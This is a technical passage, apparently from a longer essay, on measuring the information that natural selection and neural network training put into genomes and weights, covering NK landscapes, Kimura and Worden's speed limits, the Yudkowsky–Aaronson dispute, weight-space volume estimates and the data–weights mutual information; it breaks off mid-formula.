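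Each of the 5 million sites can change to three other nucleotides, so every genome has 15 million neighbours. Evolution stops when the population's genome is fitter than all of them. That genome is the best of 15,000,001 random draws, and the best of n draws typically ranks in about the top 1/n of the whole distribution. Roughly one possible genome in 15 million is therefore at least as fit, which gives

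log₂(15,000,001) ≈ 24 bits

The value differs from peak to peak by one or two bits. The population also passed through about 17 earlier genomes, each with 15 million neighbours, but even a genome fitter than all of those neighbours would have only about 28 bits of selected information.

Counting the mutations that take over gives the same figure. If every fitter neighbour is equally likely to take over, each takeover moves the population to a random rank among the genomes fitter than its previous one. This adds 1.44 bits on average, so about 17 takeovers add about 24 bits. A population with a genome of 3 billion sites would stop after about 23 takeovers, with 33 bits.

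The supplement to Peck and Waxman also arrives at 24 bits, from an argument about sending messages. A sender chooses a fitness landscape, which assigns a fitness to every genome, and lets a population evolve on it from a random start. When evolution stops, the sender gives one organism to the receiver, who looks up its genome in a code book. The sender can't know which peak the population will reach, so the book must give all the peaks of that landscape the same meaning. With L sites, a random genome is a peak with probability 1/(3L+1), so a landscape has about 4^L/(3L+1) peaks. Dividing the 4^L genomes into groups of that size gives about 3L+1 possible messages, and log₂(3L+1) is 24 bits. The argument concerns how much an organism can reveal about its environment, so it is not an independent check of the genome's rank. The figures agree because both depend on the chance that one genome is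 fitter than 3L others.

The same model gives a very different result without interactions between sites. Each site then has one best nucleotide whatever the others are, so the population always reaches the fittest genome. This changes about 3.75 million of the 5 million sites, since a random starting genome already has the best nucleotide at about a quarter of them. No other genome is as fit as the final one, so selected information is log₂(4^5,000,000), or 10 million bits. Site counting gives the same figure for both versions of the model.

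Large populations do not necessarily escape poor peaks. In an infinite asexual population, several mutations can occur at once and produce the fittest genome directly. But Peck and Waxman show that an infinite sexual population can stay near a lower peak indefinitely, even though every possible genome arises in each generation. Interactions between sites are common in real organisms, but nobody has shown that they are as extreme as in this example. The 50 to 80 MB of constrained DNA in the human genome is therefore compatible with anything from close to 2 bits of selected information per site down to very little.

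### Networks found by guessing

A network's baseline is easier to sample than a genome's, because a computer can draw random weights and test them. *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2023) trained networks with a "guess-and-check" optimizer, which draws random weights until a network classifies every training example correctly. The fraction of successful draws estimates the share of weight space with a perfect training score, and minus log₂ of that fraction is the selected information.

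*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) compares this share with the result of labelling images by coin toss. A coin gets n two-way labels right with probability 1/2ⁿ, so a perfect score has n bits of selected information. At that rate, fitting 16 images takes about 65,000 draws on average, and fitting 32 takes over 4 billion. The experiments used at most 32 images.

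Real networks can be far from the coin-toss figure in either direction. *Density of states in neural networks* (Mele, Menichetti and colleagues, 2024) estimated how many weight settings produce each number of errors in small networks whose weights are all +1 or −1. A network with 100 such weights has about 10³⁰ settings, and testing them all at one per nanosecond would take more than 10¹³ years. The paper instead used the Wang–Landau algorithm, which physicists developed to count rare states of matter. The algorithm moves through the settings at random and adds a penalty to each error level it visits, which makes it less likely to return to that level. Once it visits all levels equally often, the total penalty on each level shows how common that level is.

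In one experiment, a network with 41 two-valued weights had to separate two clusters totalling 60 points. When the clusters overlapped, most weight settings misclassified about half of the points. When the clusters lay far apart in opposite directions, most settings classified either every point correctly or every point wrongly. Reversing the sign of every weight turns a perfect setting into a completely wrong one, so the two kinds are equally common and more than a quarter of all settings must be perfect. A perfect score then has between 1 and 2 bits of selected information, even though it requires 60 correct labels. With random labels on the same points, a perfect score would have about 60 bits by the coin-toss figure. The weights can supply at most 41 bits, so usually no setting would fit those labels.

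A perfect training score is a poor guide to performance on new data. Peleg and Hein collected 2,000 networks by guessing and 2,000 by gradient descent, all of which correctly classified the same 16 images of the handwritten digits 0 and 7. On new images, the guessed networks averaged 82.8% and the trained ones 96.3%. Both groups have the same selected information if the score is training accuracy, but the trained networks have more if it is accuracy on new images, because few random networks do as well. *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* had found the two methods about equally good, but Peleg and Hein attribute this to starting weights so large that gradient descent almost stopped once it had fitted the training images.

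In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) used the Wang–Landau algorithm to extend the comparison to 600 training images in ten classes. The table gives the accuracy of their simplest network on new images of handwritten digits. This network has 75,958 weights, each either +1 or −1.

| Training images | Typical random network that fits them all | Gradient descent |
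|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% |

The advantage of gradient descent fell from 30 percentage points to under 14, and it also shrank in most of Pakman and colleagues' other comparisons. With more training images, a network that fits them all by chance is usually better. The study measured only the relative sizes of the regions explored, so its results do not show how many bits a perfect training score takes. Guessing all 600 ten-way labels correctly at random would take about 2,000 bits, and even a unique setting of the weights would take at most 75,958 bits.

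Results differ on how width affects the accuracy of guessed networks. Peleg and Hein found that widening a network left accuracy mostly unchanged, while Pakman and colleagues generally saw it rise. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, proved that accuracy falls with width in matrix factorization, a simplified model that theorists often use in place of a full network.

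Selected information also affects how much data a learner needs. Pakman and colleagues describe the argument for guess-and-check. If a random draw produces the target function with probability p, the procedure needs at most 1/p draws on average. It in effect chooses among about 1/p candidates, so standard learning theory implies that the number of examples it needs grows with log(1/p). Random networks produce simple functions much more often than complicated ones, so a simple target has few bits of selected information and takes few examples to learn.

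### The volume around a trained language model

Random guessing will not produce a working language model, so Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, started from a trained model and measured the region of similar models around it. For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million parameters, they estimate that random initialization would land in this region with a probability of about 1 in 10^360,000,000. They count a model as similar if its predictions differ from the trained model's by an average Kullback–Leibler divergence of at most 0.01 nats, or about 0.014 bits.

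That probability corresponds to about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 bits per parameter. A file with 32 bits per parameter would hold less than 1 billion bits. Selected information can exceed file size only if the baseline makes some configurations much less likely than others. A bell curve does this, since the chance of drawing a weight more than seven standard deviations from the mean is below 2⁻³⁸. Training can move weights far from where they are likely to start.

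The estimate is also more likely to be too high than too low. Scherlis and Belrose move from the trained weights in a random direction until the model's behaviour has changed by the permitted amount, then record the distance r. They repeat this for many directions. In a space of n dimensions, the volume of the region is proportional to the average of rⁿ. (For a bell-curve baseline, they also weight each stretch of the path by its probability.) With n at 31 million, a distance 1% longer than another counts about 10^134,000 times as much. A few directions with exceptionally long distances therefore account for almost all the volume, and a random sample will miss them and underestimate it.

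The two researchers tried to find more of the long directions by favouring those in which the model's behaviour changes slowly, using statistics that a common training algorithm already collects. This increased the estimated volumes. Such estimates are very unlikely to be much too large, so the researchers treat a larger one as more accurate, but they do not know how far it still is from the true volume. Any volume they missed would lower the figure of 1.2 billion bits.

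Equally good models exist elsewhere in weight space, because reordering the units in a layer, along with their connections, leaves the network's output the same. A layer of 1,024 units has 1,024! possible orders, but accounting for them lowers the estimate by only about 8,800 bits. Nobody knows how much of the space contains models that reach the same loss in a different way, so the 1.2 billion bits is best read as a rough upper limit on selected information. This figure uses a threshold slightly looser than the trained model's own loss.

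Local volume measures how rare a network's behaviour is, so a network in a smaller region is not necessarily better. Scherlis and Belrose compared two image classifiers, one of which they "poisoned" by also training it to do badly on a separate set of images. Both did well on their training images. The poisoned network ended up in the smaller region, and so had more bits by this method, but it generalized worse.

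Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that studies models in which many parameter settings give the same result, describes how such volumes shrink as the standard rises. Let V(c) be the volume of weights near a minimum whose loss is at most c above that minimum. For small c,

V(c) ~ c^λ

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. Since selected information is minus log₂ of a volume, halving c adds λ bits. For example, if the loss is w² for a single weight w, the weights with a loss of at most c lie between −√c and √c, so λ is 1/2 and halving c adds half a bit. Adding a second weight that affects the loss in the same way raises λ to 1, but adding one with no effect leaves it at 1/2. In general, λ is n/2 if the loss rises quadratically in every direction, and smaller if it rises more slowly than that in some directions.

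For Pythia, Scherlis and Belrose found an exponent close to n/2. Making the cutoff ten times stricter would therefore add about 51 million bits, roughly 4% of the total. Other researchers have measured smaller exponents for the training loss. Scherlis and Belrose suspect that the difference comes from using similarity instead of loss, or from their bell-curve baseline. The exponent gives only the number of bits that a stricter cutoff adds, so it can't determine the total.

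### Baseline and parametrization

For genomes, the simplest baseline treats all sequences as equally likely. Hledík and colleagues instead use neutral evolution, which is more realistic because mutation produces some nucleotides more often than others. If an organism needs a particular nucleotide at a site, that requirement contributes 2 bits when all four are equally likely, but only 1.3 bits when mutation alone would put the right one there 40% of the time.

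A uniform baseline without limits may not work for networks. Scherlis and Belrose trained a network on images of digits in which some pixels were never used. The weights attached to those pixels can take any value without affecting the output, so the region of equally good networks is infinitely large. The initialization distribution avoids this problem because its total probability is 1.

A change of baseline sometimes makes no difference to how improbable the result is. Peleg and Hein used networks in which multiplying all the weights of a layer by the same positive number does not change how the network classifies an image. Drawing weights between −0.2 and 0.2 instead of between −1 and 1 therefore does not change the share of perfect classifiers. The narrower range does have a large effect on gradient descent, which depends on the size of the starting weights.

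The count also depends on how a network expresses a function. Consider a network that multiplies its input by a slope, where a higher slope scores better. If the slope is a single weight, drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, the probability of a slope of at least 0.5 is 1/4, which gives a count of 2 bits. If the slope is instead the product of two such weights, the network can still represent the same functions, but the probability falls to about 0.077 and the count rises to 3.7 bits.

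Local volumes have a further problem, which *Energy-entropy competition and the effectiveness of stochastic gradient descent in machine learning* (2018) describes for networks that only multiply and add. Weights of 1 and 1 have the same product as weights of 10 and 0.1, so both pairs compute the same function. But the band of nearly equivalent weights is about seven times narrower around the second pair, a difference of 2.8 bits. A volume measured outwards from one network therefore depends partly on which of several equivalent networks training happened to find. Selected information as defined here avoids this problem because it counts every setting that scores as well, wherever it lies.

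Genomes have a similar problem. Peck and Waxman imagine two species with identical bodies, one of which uses twice as many sites to encode its body. They object that counting sites gives that species twice as many bits. Selected information can also double, because if every extra site needs a particular nucleotide, the share of random genomes that work is squared.

Ranking bodies instead of genomes removes this difference, but the number of bits then depends on the scale used to measure the bodies. Suppose plants can be up to 4 metres tall and taller plants are fitter. If all heights are equally likely, 75% of plants reach at least 1 metre, which gives 0.42 bits. If all square roots of height are equally likely, only 50% of plants reach that height, which gives 1 bit. Peck and Waxman think a method they published in 2023 for transforming such measurements may solve the problem.

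### Objections to the measure

Some readers have objected that the measure depends on the observer. In the discussion beneath *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, one reader argued that someone who knew everything about an optimizer would never be surprised by its results, and would have to conclude that it did no optimizing. Another replied that the calculation assumes no optimizer is present, whatever the observer knows about it. Even so, someone has to work out what would have happened without the optimizer, which can be hard in everyday cases such as a person looking for a taco. It is easier for networks, because the training code specifies the distribution of starting weights. For genomes, biologists can estimate the answer from mutation rates and population sizes.

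A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* compared the measure to a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. If an optimizer always achieves at least 100 bits, a result of 10 bits is evidence that the optimizer was absent, even though chance does that well only once in 1,024 tries. This objection is sound if the aim is to detect an optimizer. It matters much less for evolution and training, where we know that selection or gradient descent took place and the only question is how rare the result is.

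Another commenter raised the difficulty of the search. If one landscape has a single hill and another of the same size has many, the highest point is equally rare in both, but a climber who only goes up is sure to reach it in the first and will probably get stuck in the second. Yudkowsky replied to this comment that effort is a separate question. In the two versions of the NK model, the same procedure of accepting any helpful mutation collects 10 million bits on the smooth landscape and about 24 on the rugged one. A large amount of selected information can therefore come from an easy landscape as well as from a powerful search.

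The measure also ignores how much better one result is than another. In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, coming second out of three seems a greater achievement if the second outcome is almost as good as the first than if it is barely better than the third, but the ranking is the same. The essay considers two ways to include the sizes of the gaps, but ends without a solution. One compares every outcome with the worst, so adding a terrible outcome that could never happen can make the measured optimisation arbitrarily low. The other, due to John Wentworth, doubles the number of bits if all the utilities double, even though doubling them changes no preference.

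Natural selection is affected by the sizes of fitness differences as well as their order. A variant with a 5% fitness advantage spreads much more reliably than one with a 0.001% advantage, which drift can easily overwhelm in a small population. So it is not quite right to say, as one reader replied, that natural selection and gradient descent need only an ordering and that sizes matter only to an agent choosing between gambles. One remedy is to treat differences too small for selection to act on as ties, which increases the number of types that count as equally fit and so lowers the selected information.

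The measure is hard to use in practice because it requires knowing how many configurations are as good as a given one. Even a stretch of 10 DNA sites has more than a million possible sequences, and testing the fitness of all of them would give an answer only for those sites in organisms with the same DNA everywhere else. Yudkowsky offers the measure as an ideal against which to judge more convenient ones, as do Peck and Waxman.

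## How fast natural selection draws information from the environment

A genome's transmitted information is the mutual information between the genome and the environment that shaped it. It can be small even when the genome is very improbable. Since the 1960s, biologists have tried to work out how much information selection can add at most in one generation. Their estimates of this limit range from a fraction of a bit to thousands of bits, partly because they measured different quantities and partly because recombination can make selection far more efficient.

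### Copying a genome and gaining information

A human egg or sperm carries one copy of the genome, nearly 800 MB as a file. Almost all of that sequence comes unchanged from a parent, so it adds no information about the environment beyond what the parents' genomes contained. Copying can't increase the mutual information between genomes and environments, and copying errors gradually reduce it.

McGee (2021), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating adaptive information*, uses an example from the philosopher Nicholas Shea to show how selection adds information about the environment to a population's genes. One variant of a gene produces thick fur and another produces thin fur. At first both are equally common in cold and warm places, so an animal's variant carries no information about the climate. Selection then favours thick fur in the cold and thin fur in the warmth. If each variant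 takes over completely where it is favoured, and the two climates are equally common, the gene carries 1 bit about the climate. If each reaches only 90%, the gene carries about 0.53 bits. Later generations can inherit this information without adding any more.

### A limit from the number of deaths

The number of offspring limits how fast selection can work. Suppose that 2 of every 16 offspring survive to breed. Even if all its bearers survive, a genotype with frequency p among the offspring has a frequency of at most 8p among the survivors. Its surprisal, log₂(1/p), therefore falls by at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits per generation. A genotype that starts in one individual in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits, so it needs at least four generations to spread to the whole population.

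In asexual reproduction, offspring inherit whole genotypes apart from new mutations. After t generations, a genotype can be at most 8ᵗ times as common as it would have been without selection, whatever the environment, so selection can transmit at most 3t bits to a single genome. Any accidental deaths bring the actual gain below this limit.

In a related result from 1957, the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane showed that the number of deaths needed to establish a variant does not depend on the strength of selection (recounted in de Vladar and Barton, 2011, *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology*). In the simplest case, a variant with frequency p has a small fitness advantage s. Each generation, selection removes a fraction s(1−p) of the population and raises p by about sp(1−p). Dividing the first quantity by the second cancels s and gives 1/p, the deaths per unit of increase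 in p, as a fraction of the population. Adding this up from a starting frequency p₀ gives total deaths of about ln(1/p₀) times the population size. For a variant that starts at 1 in 1,024, that is 6.9 times the population, spread over however many generations the variant needs to take over.

Kimura noticed that the same logarithm, taken to base 2, is the information gained when the variant takes over. Kimura (1960), in *Genetic load of a population and its significance in evolution*, turned the connection into a rate:

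H = Lₑ/ln 2 ≈ 1.44Lₑ bits per generation

Lₑ is the substitutional load, the fitness that a population loses while better variants replace worse ones. Kimura put it at 0.199, using Haldane's estimate of one gene substitution every 300 generations and his own hypothesis that evolution tends to minimize the total load. This gave 0.29 bits per generation, and he estimated a total on the order of 10⁸ bits, or about 12 MB, for the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian period. He compared this total with a physicist's estimate of 10⁷ to 10⁹ bits for the information content of a human being.

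Kimura's *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961) repeats these totals. Like his 10 bits for a single takeover, they measure improbability. They would measure transmitted information only if the environment could have favored different genes.

Robert Worden extended the limit to sexual species in 1995. *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) restates his result that a species with an average of N offspring per pair gains at most about log₂(N/2) bits per generation in the long run. For 16 offspring, the limit is again 3 bits. Worden measures this information by how narrowly a species' visible traits cluster. A species gains 1 bit if it goes from an even mixture of blue and brown eyes to all blue, or if the spread of its body weights halves. He concedes that the proof was not rigorous, and that a species can briefly exceed the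 limit by switching an old trait back on. For example, moles that had lost their eyes but kept the genes for them could regain complete eyes in a few generations.

### The 25-megabyte calculation

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, used the limit to estimate how much meaningful DNA a mammal can have. He took 1 bit per generation as typical for mammals, which corresponds to selection removing half of all offspring. This bit is spread across the whole gene pool, because an animal with a very useful variant will often outbreed one with a slightly useful variant, regardless of which has better genes elsewhere.

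Yudkowsky then argued that most of selection's effect goes into repairing damage. Mammals miscopy about one base in 10⁸ per generation. At equilibrium, selection must remove harmful mutations as fast as copying introduces them, and he assumed that removing each one takes one death. A mutation that kills only one in 10,000 of its carriers may spread to about 10,000 animals before it causes that death. Maintaining a slightly useful base therefore takes as many deaths as maintaining a vital one. A genome with 10⁸ meaningful bases acquires about one harmful mutation per copy, which he took to be the most that 1 bit of selection could remove. At 2 bits per base, 10⁸ bases come to 25 MB. Yudkowsky concluded that nearly all the DNA that looked like junk really was junk.

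The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected in the comments that the argument confused two senses of information. Bits of selection measure how many possibilities deaths can eliminate, but biologists who ask how much DNA is meaningful are counting the bases that do something. Aaronson imagined a program in which the programmer chooses only K bits, and most of the code arises at random or follows from earlier code. Every bit of the finished program might still affect what it does.

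Yudkowsky replied that the two counts are nearly equal in a genome. Copying errors affect every base that matters, however it got there, and selection has to remove them. He accepted that duplicating a gene can add many useful bases at once, but said that selection must then protect those bases too. Aaronson agreed that this was a stronger argument than the one he had attacked, because it concerned how much DNA selection can maintain rather than how fast it can gather information. But he said that a genome might reliably hold far more than the limit allowed if some genes could compensate for errors in others, as in an error-correcting code. He thought this unlikely in real organisms.

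A simulation also produced results that conflicted with the argument. In Yudkowsky's program, each pair of parents had four children, who inherited a random mixture of their genes, and the better half of all the children survived. With a mutation rate of 0.1 per site, 1 bit of selection should have maintained about 10 good sites, but the program maintained about 20. Wei Dai, another commenter, rewrote it to run faster and found that the number of good sites grew with 1/m², where m is the mutation rate, instead of 1/m. At a rate of 0.005, about 947 of 1,000 sites stayed good, although the limit under the original argument was 200. When another reader changed the program to asexual reproduction, the number of good sites roughly followed the 1/m pattern that Yudkowsky had expected: 6 at a rate of 0.1, 12 or 13 at 0.05, and 27 at 0.025.

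A summary of the dispute on the discussion site LessWrong explains the difference by how many mutations each death removes. Suppose the average organism carries n harmful mutations. If mating is random, the number varies by about √n between organisms, so removing the worse half of the population lowers the average by about √n. Selection can therefore offset about √n new mutations per organism in each generation. If there are M sites and a fixed share of them carry harmful mutations, n is proportional to M. Each generation, mutation adds about mM errors, where m is the mutation rate per site, and selection removes about √M, so the two balance when M is around 1/m².

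Yudkowsky added a warning to the post asking readers not to cite the calculation. He withdrew only the part he had worked out himself. He still thought that evolution gains about one bit per generation, because species don't visibly gain thousands of bits. He also still cited the small number of human genes as evidence that most DNA is junk.

Parts of the argument hold under narrower conditions. The 3-bit limit is correct for a population whose members pass on whole genotypes. The limit of about 10⁸ bases is roughly right for asexual populations, although very large ones can maintain somewhat more, and for sites where any error is fatal, since recombination can't help an embryo that dies of a single mutation. The argument fails where it assumes that a death removes only one mutation. Without that assumption, it doesn't limit mammals to 25 MB. Rands and colleagues estimate that at least 220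 million base pairs in the human genome are constrained, more than twice the limit of about 10⁸.

### Recombination and the square root of G

MacKay had described a model in 1999 that accounts for Wei Dai's result. A genome has G sites, each good or bad, and its fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles every generation and the fitter half survives. Random genomes have about G/2 good sites, with a standard deviation of √G/2, so the survivors average about 0.4√G more good sites than the whole population, or 4,000 more for a genome of 10⁸ sites. Recombination then reshuffles their genes, so the children vary nearly as much as their parents did and the next generation can gain about as much again. Without recombination, new variation comes only from mutation, and the population gains about one good site per generation.

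MacKay counted good sites, which are not the same as bits of transmitted information. Wei Dai illustrated the difference with a puzzle. A student who knows none of the answers is taking a test of 100 true-or-false questions, and a friend with the answer key can send her one bit. If the friend sends the answer to one question, she can expect 50.5 correct answers. If the friend instead sends whether "true" or "false" is the more common answer, and she gives that answer every time, she can expect about 54. That is about 4 more than by guessing, because the single bit makes every answer slightly more likely to be correct.

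The same thing happens in the first generation of MacKay's model. Suppose the environment determines at random which variant is good at each of a million sites. Selection adds about 400 good sites in one generation, but this raises the chance that any given site is good from 50% to only 50.04%, so the whole genome carries about half a bit about the environment. The information gain is much larger once the population is partly adapted. When 75% of the sites are good and vary independently, another generation adds about 350 good sites and about 550 bits. MacKay's √G is therefore a reasonable guide to transmitted information in the middle of adaptation, but not at the start.

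Worden replied in 2022 that MacKay's result applies to no living species. He objected that MacKay never defined a usable measure of information. He also called it absurd to assume that fitness is additive, meaning that a good site adds the same amount whatever the other sites are. Whether a protein works depends on how its amino acids fold together. A chain of chemical reactions stops if one enzyme fails, so its contribution to fitness is more like a product of the enzymes' effects than a sum.

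Treating fitness as a product weakens the √G result less than Worden suggests. Selection in MacKay's model depends only on how organisms rank, and a product of positive numbers gives the same ranking as the sum of their logarithms. The √G result fails if one bad site can reduce the product to zero, or if the effect of a site depends on the others. Peck and Waxman's rugged landscape, where no further improvement is possible after about 17 mutations, is an extreme case of dependence between sites. But many traits depend on large numbers of sites with small effects, and additive fitness is a more plausible approximation for those traits than for protein folding.

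Worden also gives an example of how slowly a complex trait should evolve. A new sense organ takes 40 bits of design and raises fitness by 20%. The complete design is too improbable to arise at once, so it evolves in ten stages of 4 bits, each raising fitness by 2%. One individual in 16 has the features for a given stage by chance, and those features take about 130 generations to spread to half the population. All ten stages therefore take about 1,300 generations, a rate of about 0.03 bits per generation. Worden can think of no way for sex to make a fitter type spread faster.

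The total of 1,300 generations assumes that each stage begins only after the previous one has spread. If each stage is useless without the previous one, Worden's figure is correct. If the stages are useful separately, recombination lets all ten spread together, and the rate approaches 0.3 bits per generation. Worden's claim that MacKay's model would let the organ evolve within one generation is weaker, because the model's gain is spread over the whole genome. With a million sites, the frequency of the good variant at any particular site initially rises by only about 0.04 percentage points per generation, so the good variants at 40 particular sites would take far longer than one generation to spread.

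### Maintaining information against mutation

In *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel*, Watkins asks how much information selection can maintain, and his definition of information matches transmitted information. He imagines that Alice, a geneticist in prison, wants to send Bob a message but can only capture wild fruit flies and choose which ones breed. Her rule for choosing encodes the message. After many generations she releases the flies, and Bob catches one and sequences its genome. The most Bob can learn is the mutual information between the rule and the genome, maximized over how often Alice uses each rule.

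Bob is allowed to catch only one fly because an organism has to develop from its own genome. If he could catch many, Alice could encode her message in the mix of genotypes in a single generation, but each fly would carry only a tiny part of it.

In Watkins's model, a genome has L two-valued sites, and each rule favours a different target sequence. The half of the population that best matches the target breeds, and each site then mutates with probability u. Selection can keep exact copies of the target if more than half of the offspring have no new mutation, which holds for genomes up to about 0.69/u sites long. A mutation rate of 0.001 therefore allows about 690 bits. The chemist Manfred Eigen and Peter Schuster had found the same limit in their work on the origin of life.

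Sexual populations can maintain far more in long genomes whose individual sites are unreliable. If p is the probability that a site matches the target, the population reaches equilibrium when

2u(p − ½) = α√(p(1−p)/L)

The left side is the loss to mutation and the right side is the gain from selection. The constant α is about 0.8 when half the population breeds. The genome carries about L[1 − h(p)] bits, where h(p) is the entropy of a site that matches with probability p. As L grows, p falls towards one half, but the information levels off at about 0.11/u² bits. For example, with a mutation rate of 0.001 and a million sites, only 69% match, yet the genome carries about 100,000 bits, nearly 150 times the limit for exact copies.

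Watkins compares such a genome to an error-correcting code, because the information is spread across all its sites and no single site matters much. This is close to the loophole that Aaronson considered unlikely. To come near 0.11/u² bits, a population needs more than about 1/(4u) members, or 25 million at a mutation rate of 10⁻⁸. Development must also be able to respond to many weak influences at once. Watkins does not know whether such codes would evolve or last. He accepts that some parts of the genome must be accurate and Eigen's limit applies to them.

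Asexual populations can't use long genomes in this way. Their limit is on the order of (ln N)/u bits for a population of size N. To match the sexual limit, N would have to grow exponentially with 1/u, which is impossible at realistic mutation rates.

### Divergence from neutral evolution

Hledík and colleagues provide a more general treatment of both gain and maintenance. They measure the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the neutral baseline at three levels. In their notation, X stands for the genotype frequencies in a population, G for the genotype of one randomly chosen member, and Z for that member's phenotype, which can be a single trait or the whole organism. With D for the divergence at each level, the three always satisfy

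D(X) ≥ D(G) ≥ D(Z)

The inequalities hold because picking an individual from a population, or developing a phenotype from a genotype, follows the same rules with or without selection. Such a step can reduce the difference between two distributions but can't increase it. For example, suppose that without selection, a population is equally likely to be all variant A or all variant B, while selection keeps every population at an even mixture. Populations with and without selection are then easy to tell apart, so D(X) is large. But a single individual has a 50% chance of carrying A in both cases, so D(G) is zero. Similarly, D(Z) is smaller than D(G) if different genotypes often produce the same phenotype.

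The main theorem limits how much D(X) can grow in one generation:

ΔD(X) ≤ kN⟨C⟩, where C = Σ x_g w_g log₂ w_g

Here x_g is the frequency of genotype g, and w_g is its fitness relative to the population average. The quantity C measures the cost of selection. It is the divergence that selection adds to one choice of a parent, and it rises with the variation in fitness. ⟨C⟩ is the average of C over the states the population might be in. Selection influences kN choices of a parent each generation, where k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 if selection affects the choice of both parents.

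If only the fittest eighth of a population breeds, C is 3 bits, the same as the classic limit for 2 survivors out of 16. In an asexual population of 1,000, the factor N allows D(X) to grow by up to 3,000 bits in one generation, but the classic limit still applies to D(G), which can grow by at most 3. The other bits describe the composition of the whole population, like the messages that Bob could read only by catching many flies. Recombination removes the 3-bit limit on D(G), although D(G) still can't exceed D(X).

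The 2007 commenters had argued about the same factor. Wei Dai pointed out that specifying which half of a population dies takes nearly one bit per individual, or about 96 bits for a population of 100. Yudkowsky answered that not all of this information would end up in the gene frequencies of a population that reshuffles its genes. The theorem is compatible with both remarks because it limits the gain but doesn't guarantee that a population reaches the limit.

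Weak selection comes closest to this limit. Suppose a new variant appears as a single copy in a population of 100 and no further mutations occur. By chance alone, it has a 1% probability of taking over. To make its success certain, selection must allow only its bearer to breed. This gains log₂ 100 = 6.6 bits at a cost C of 6.6 units, or 1 bit per unit. If selection only doubles the variant's chances to 2%, it gains less than 0.006 bits, but at a far lower cost. As selection gets weaker, the gain per unit of cost approaches N bits, where N is the population size (here 100). Strong selection is less efficient because much of its cost goes into making the variant spread faster, which does not affect where the population ends up. Hledík and colleagues say this is why Kimura and Worden, who used deterministic models, found much tighter limits.

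For a sexual population of 10,000 with a cost of selection of 0.03, the theorem would allow a gain of 600 bits per generation. Hledík and colleagues doubt that real species have sustained such rates, because some of the selection on those species is strong and changing conditions can undo earlier gains.

Selection also has to maintain the information a population already has. At equilibrium, D(X) stops growing, but selection keeps removing new harmful mutations, so C stays above zero. An earlier bound by Ville Mustonen and Michael Lässig, based on how fast adaptation raises fitness, falls to zero at equilibrium. The two bounds therefore differ most when a population is well adapted and nearly all of its selection maintains existing information.

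Hledík and colleagues simulated the maintenance of information in a population of 40 with 1,000 sites, free recombination and a 1% advantage for each good variant. Selection maintained 88 bits, less than a tenth of a bit per site, at a cost of 0.0012 bits per generation, or about 71,000 bits per unit of cost. Strong selection maintains about ln 2/μ bits per unit of cost, where μ is the mutation rate, or roughly 1,400 here. Weak selection on many sites was therefore about 50 times as efficient. This advantage shrinks without recombination. It also shrinks when selection is strong overall, because chance associations between sites then interfere with it. Hledík and colleagues have no general theorem for maintenance like the one for gain.

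### When divergence equals transmitted information

D(G) compares evolution in one environment with neutral evolution, whereas transmitted information depends on how the results differ between environments. The average D(G) equals the transmitted information if pooling the genotypes from every possible environment, weighted by each environment's probability, gives the distribution that neutral evolution would produce. This is true of Watkins's flies when Alice uses every target equally often. Each target produces a different set of genomes, but together the sets cover the possible sequences evenly, as mutation alone would.

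D(G) is larger than the transmitted information when the environments share some selection pressures. McGee simulated eight genotypes, all equally common at first, in four environments that each favoured a different one. The populations were infinitely large and had no mutation, so only selection could change the genotype frequencies. Selection left one genotype in each environment, a divergence of 3 bits. But four of the eight genotypes died out everywhere, which accounts for 1 of those bits and doesn't help distinguish the environments. The other 2 bits were transmitted information, just enough to identify one environment out of four. When two environments favoured one genotype and the other two favoured another, only 1 bit was transmitted. If all four had favoured the same genotype, the divergence would still have been 3 bits, but the transmitted information would have been zero. Many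 genes resemble this last case, because every cell has to copy its DNA and make proteins wherever it lives.

Transmitted information can also be positive when D(G) is zero. If immigrants from elsewhere regularly bring one neutral variant into cold regions and another into warm ones, an animal's variant partly predicts the climate without any selection. Neutral evolution with the same migration would produce the same pattern, so there is no divergence from the baseline. Drift can produce a similar pattern when few populations are sampled. McGee found apparent mutual information between neutral genotypes and four environments when each environment had a single population, because the populations differed by chance. With more populations in each environment, these differences averaged out and the mutual information fell towards zero.

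## How much information training draws from its data

In evolution, deaths limit how much information selection can add to a genome in one generation. Pretraining rarely lacks information, since every token of text supplies a correction, but the weights keep only a small part of it. The bits shown to a model are the size of the text as data, about 16 bits per token with a vocabulary the size of GPT-4's. The new bits are the surprisal of each token under the model's predictions at the time. The retained bits are those the finished weights still hold. Someone who watches 1,000 tosses of a fair coin receives 1,000 new bits, because no toss is predictable, but learns little more than that the coin is fair.

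### Mutual information between weights and data

Transmitted information, I(S;W), is not a useful measure of what the finished weights W retain from the training data S in ordinary training, although it seems the natural one. Gradient descent with a known seed is deterministic, so the data completely determine the weights. Suppose the data are two temperature readings, and training sets a single weight to their average. If all three are real numbers with endless decimals, every further decimal of the weight gives more information about the readings, and the total has no limit. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) states the general result that I(S;W) tends to infinity if training is deterministic and both the data and the weights are continuous.

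Text is made of discrete tokens, so its entropy H(S) is finite, and I(S;W) can't exceed it. Two different texts will almost never produce the same real-valued weights, so anyone who could read the weights with unlimited precision could work out which text the model had trained on. I(S;W) then equals H(S), even if training consisted of one tiny step that barely changed the model's predictions.

Adding noise to the weights hides the decimals that don't matter. Suppose a weight has variance P across the datasets that might have occurred, and someone adds bell-curve noise with variance σ². The noisy weight then carries at most

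½ log₂(1 + P/σ²) bits

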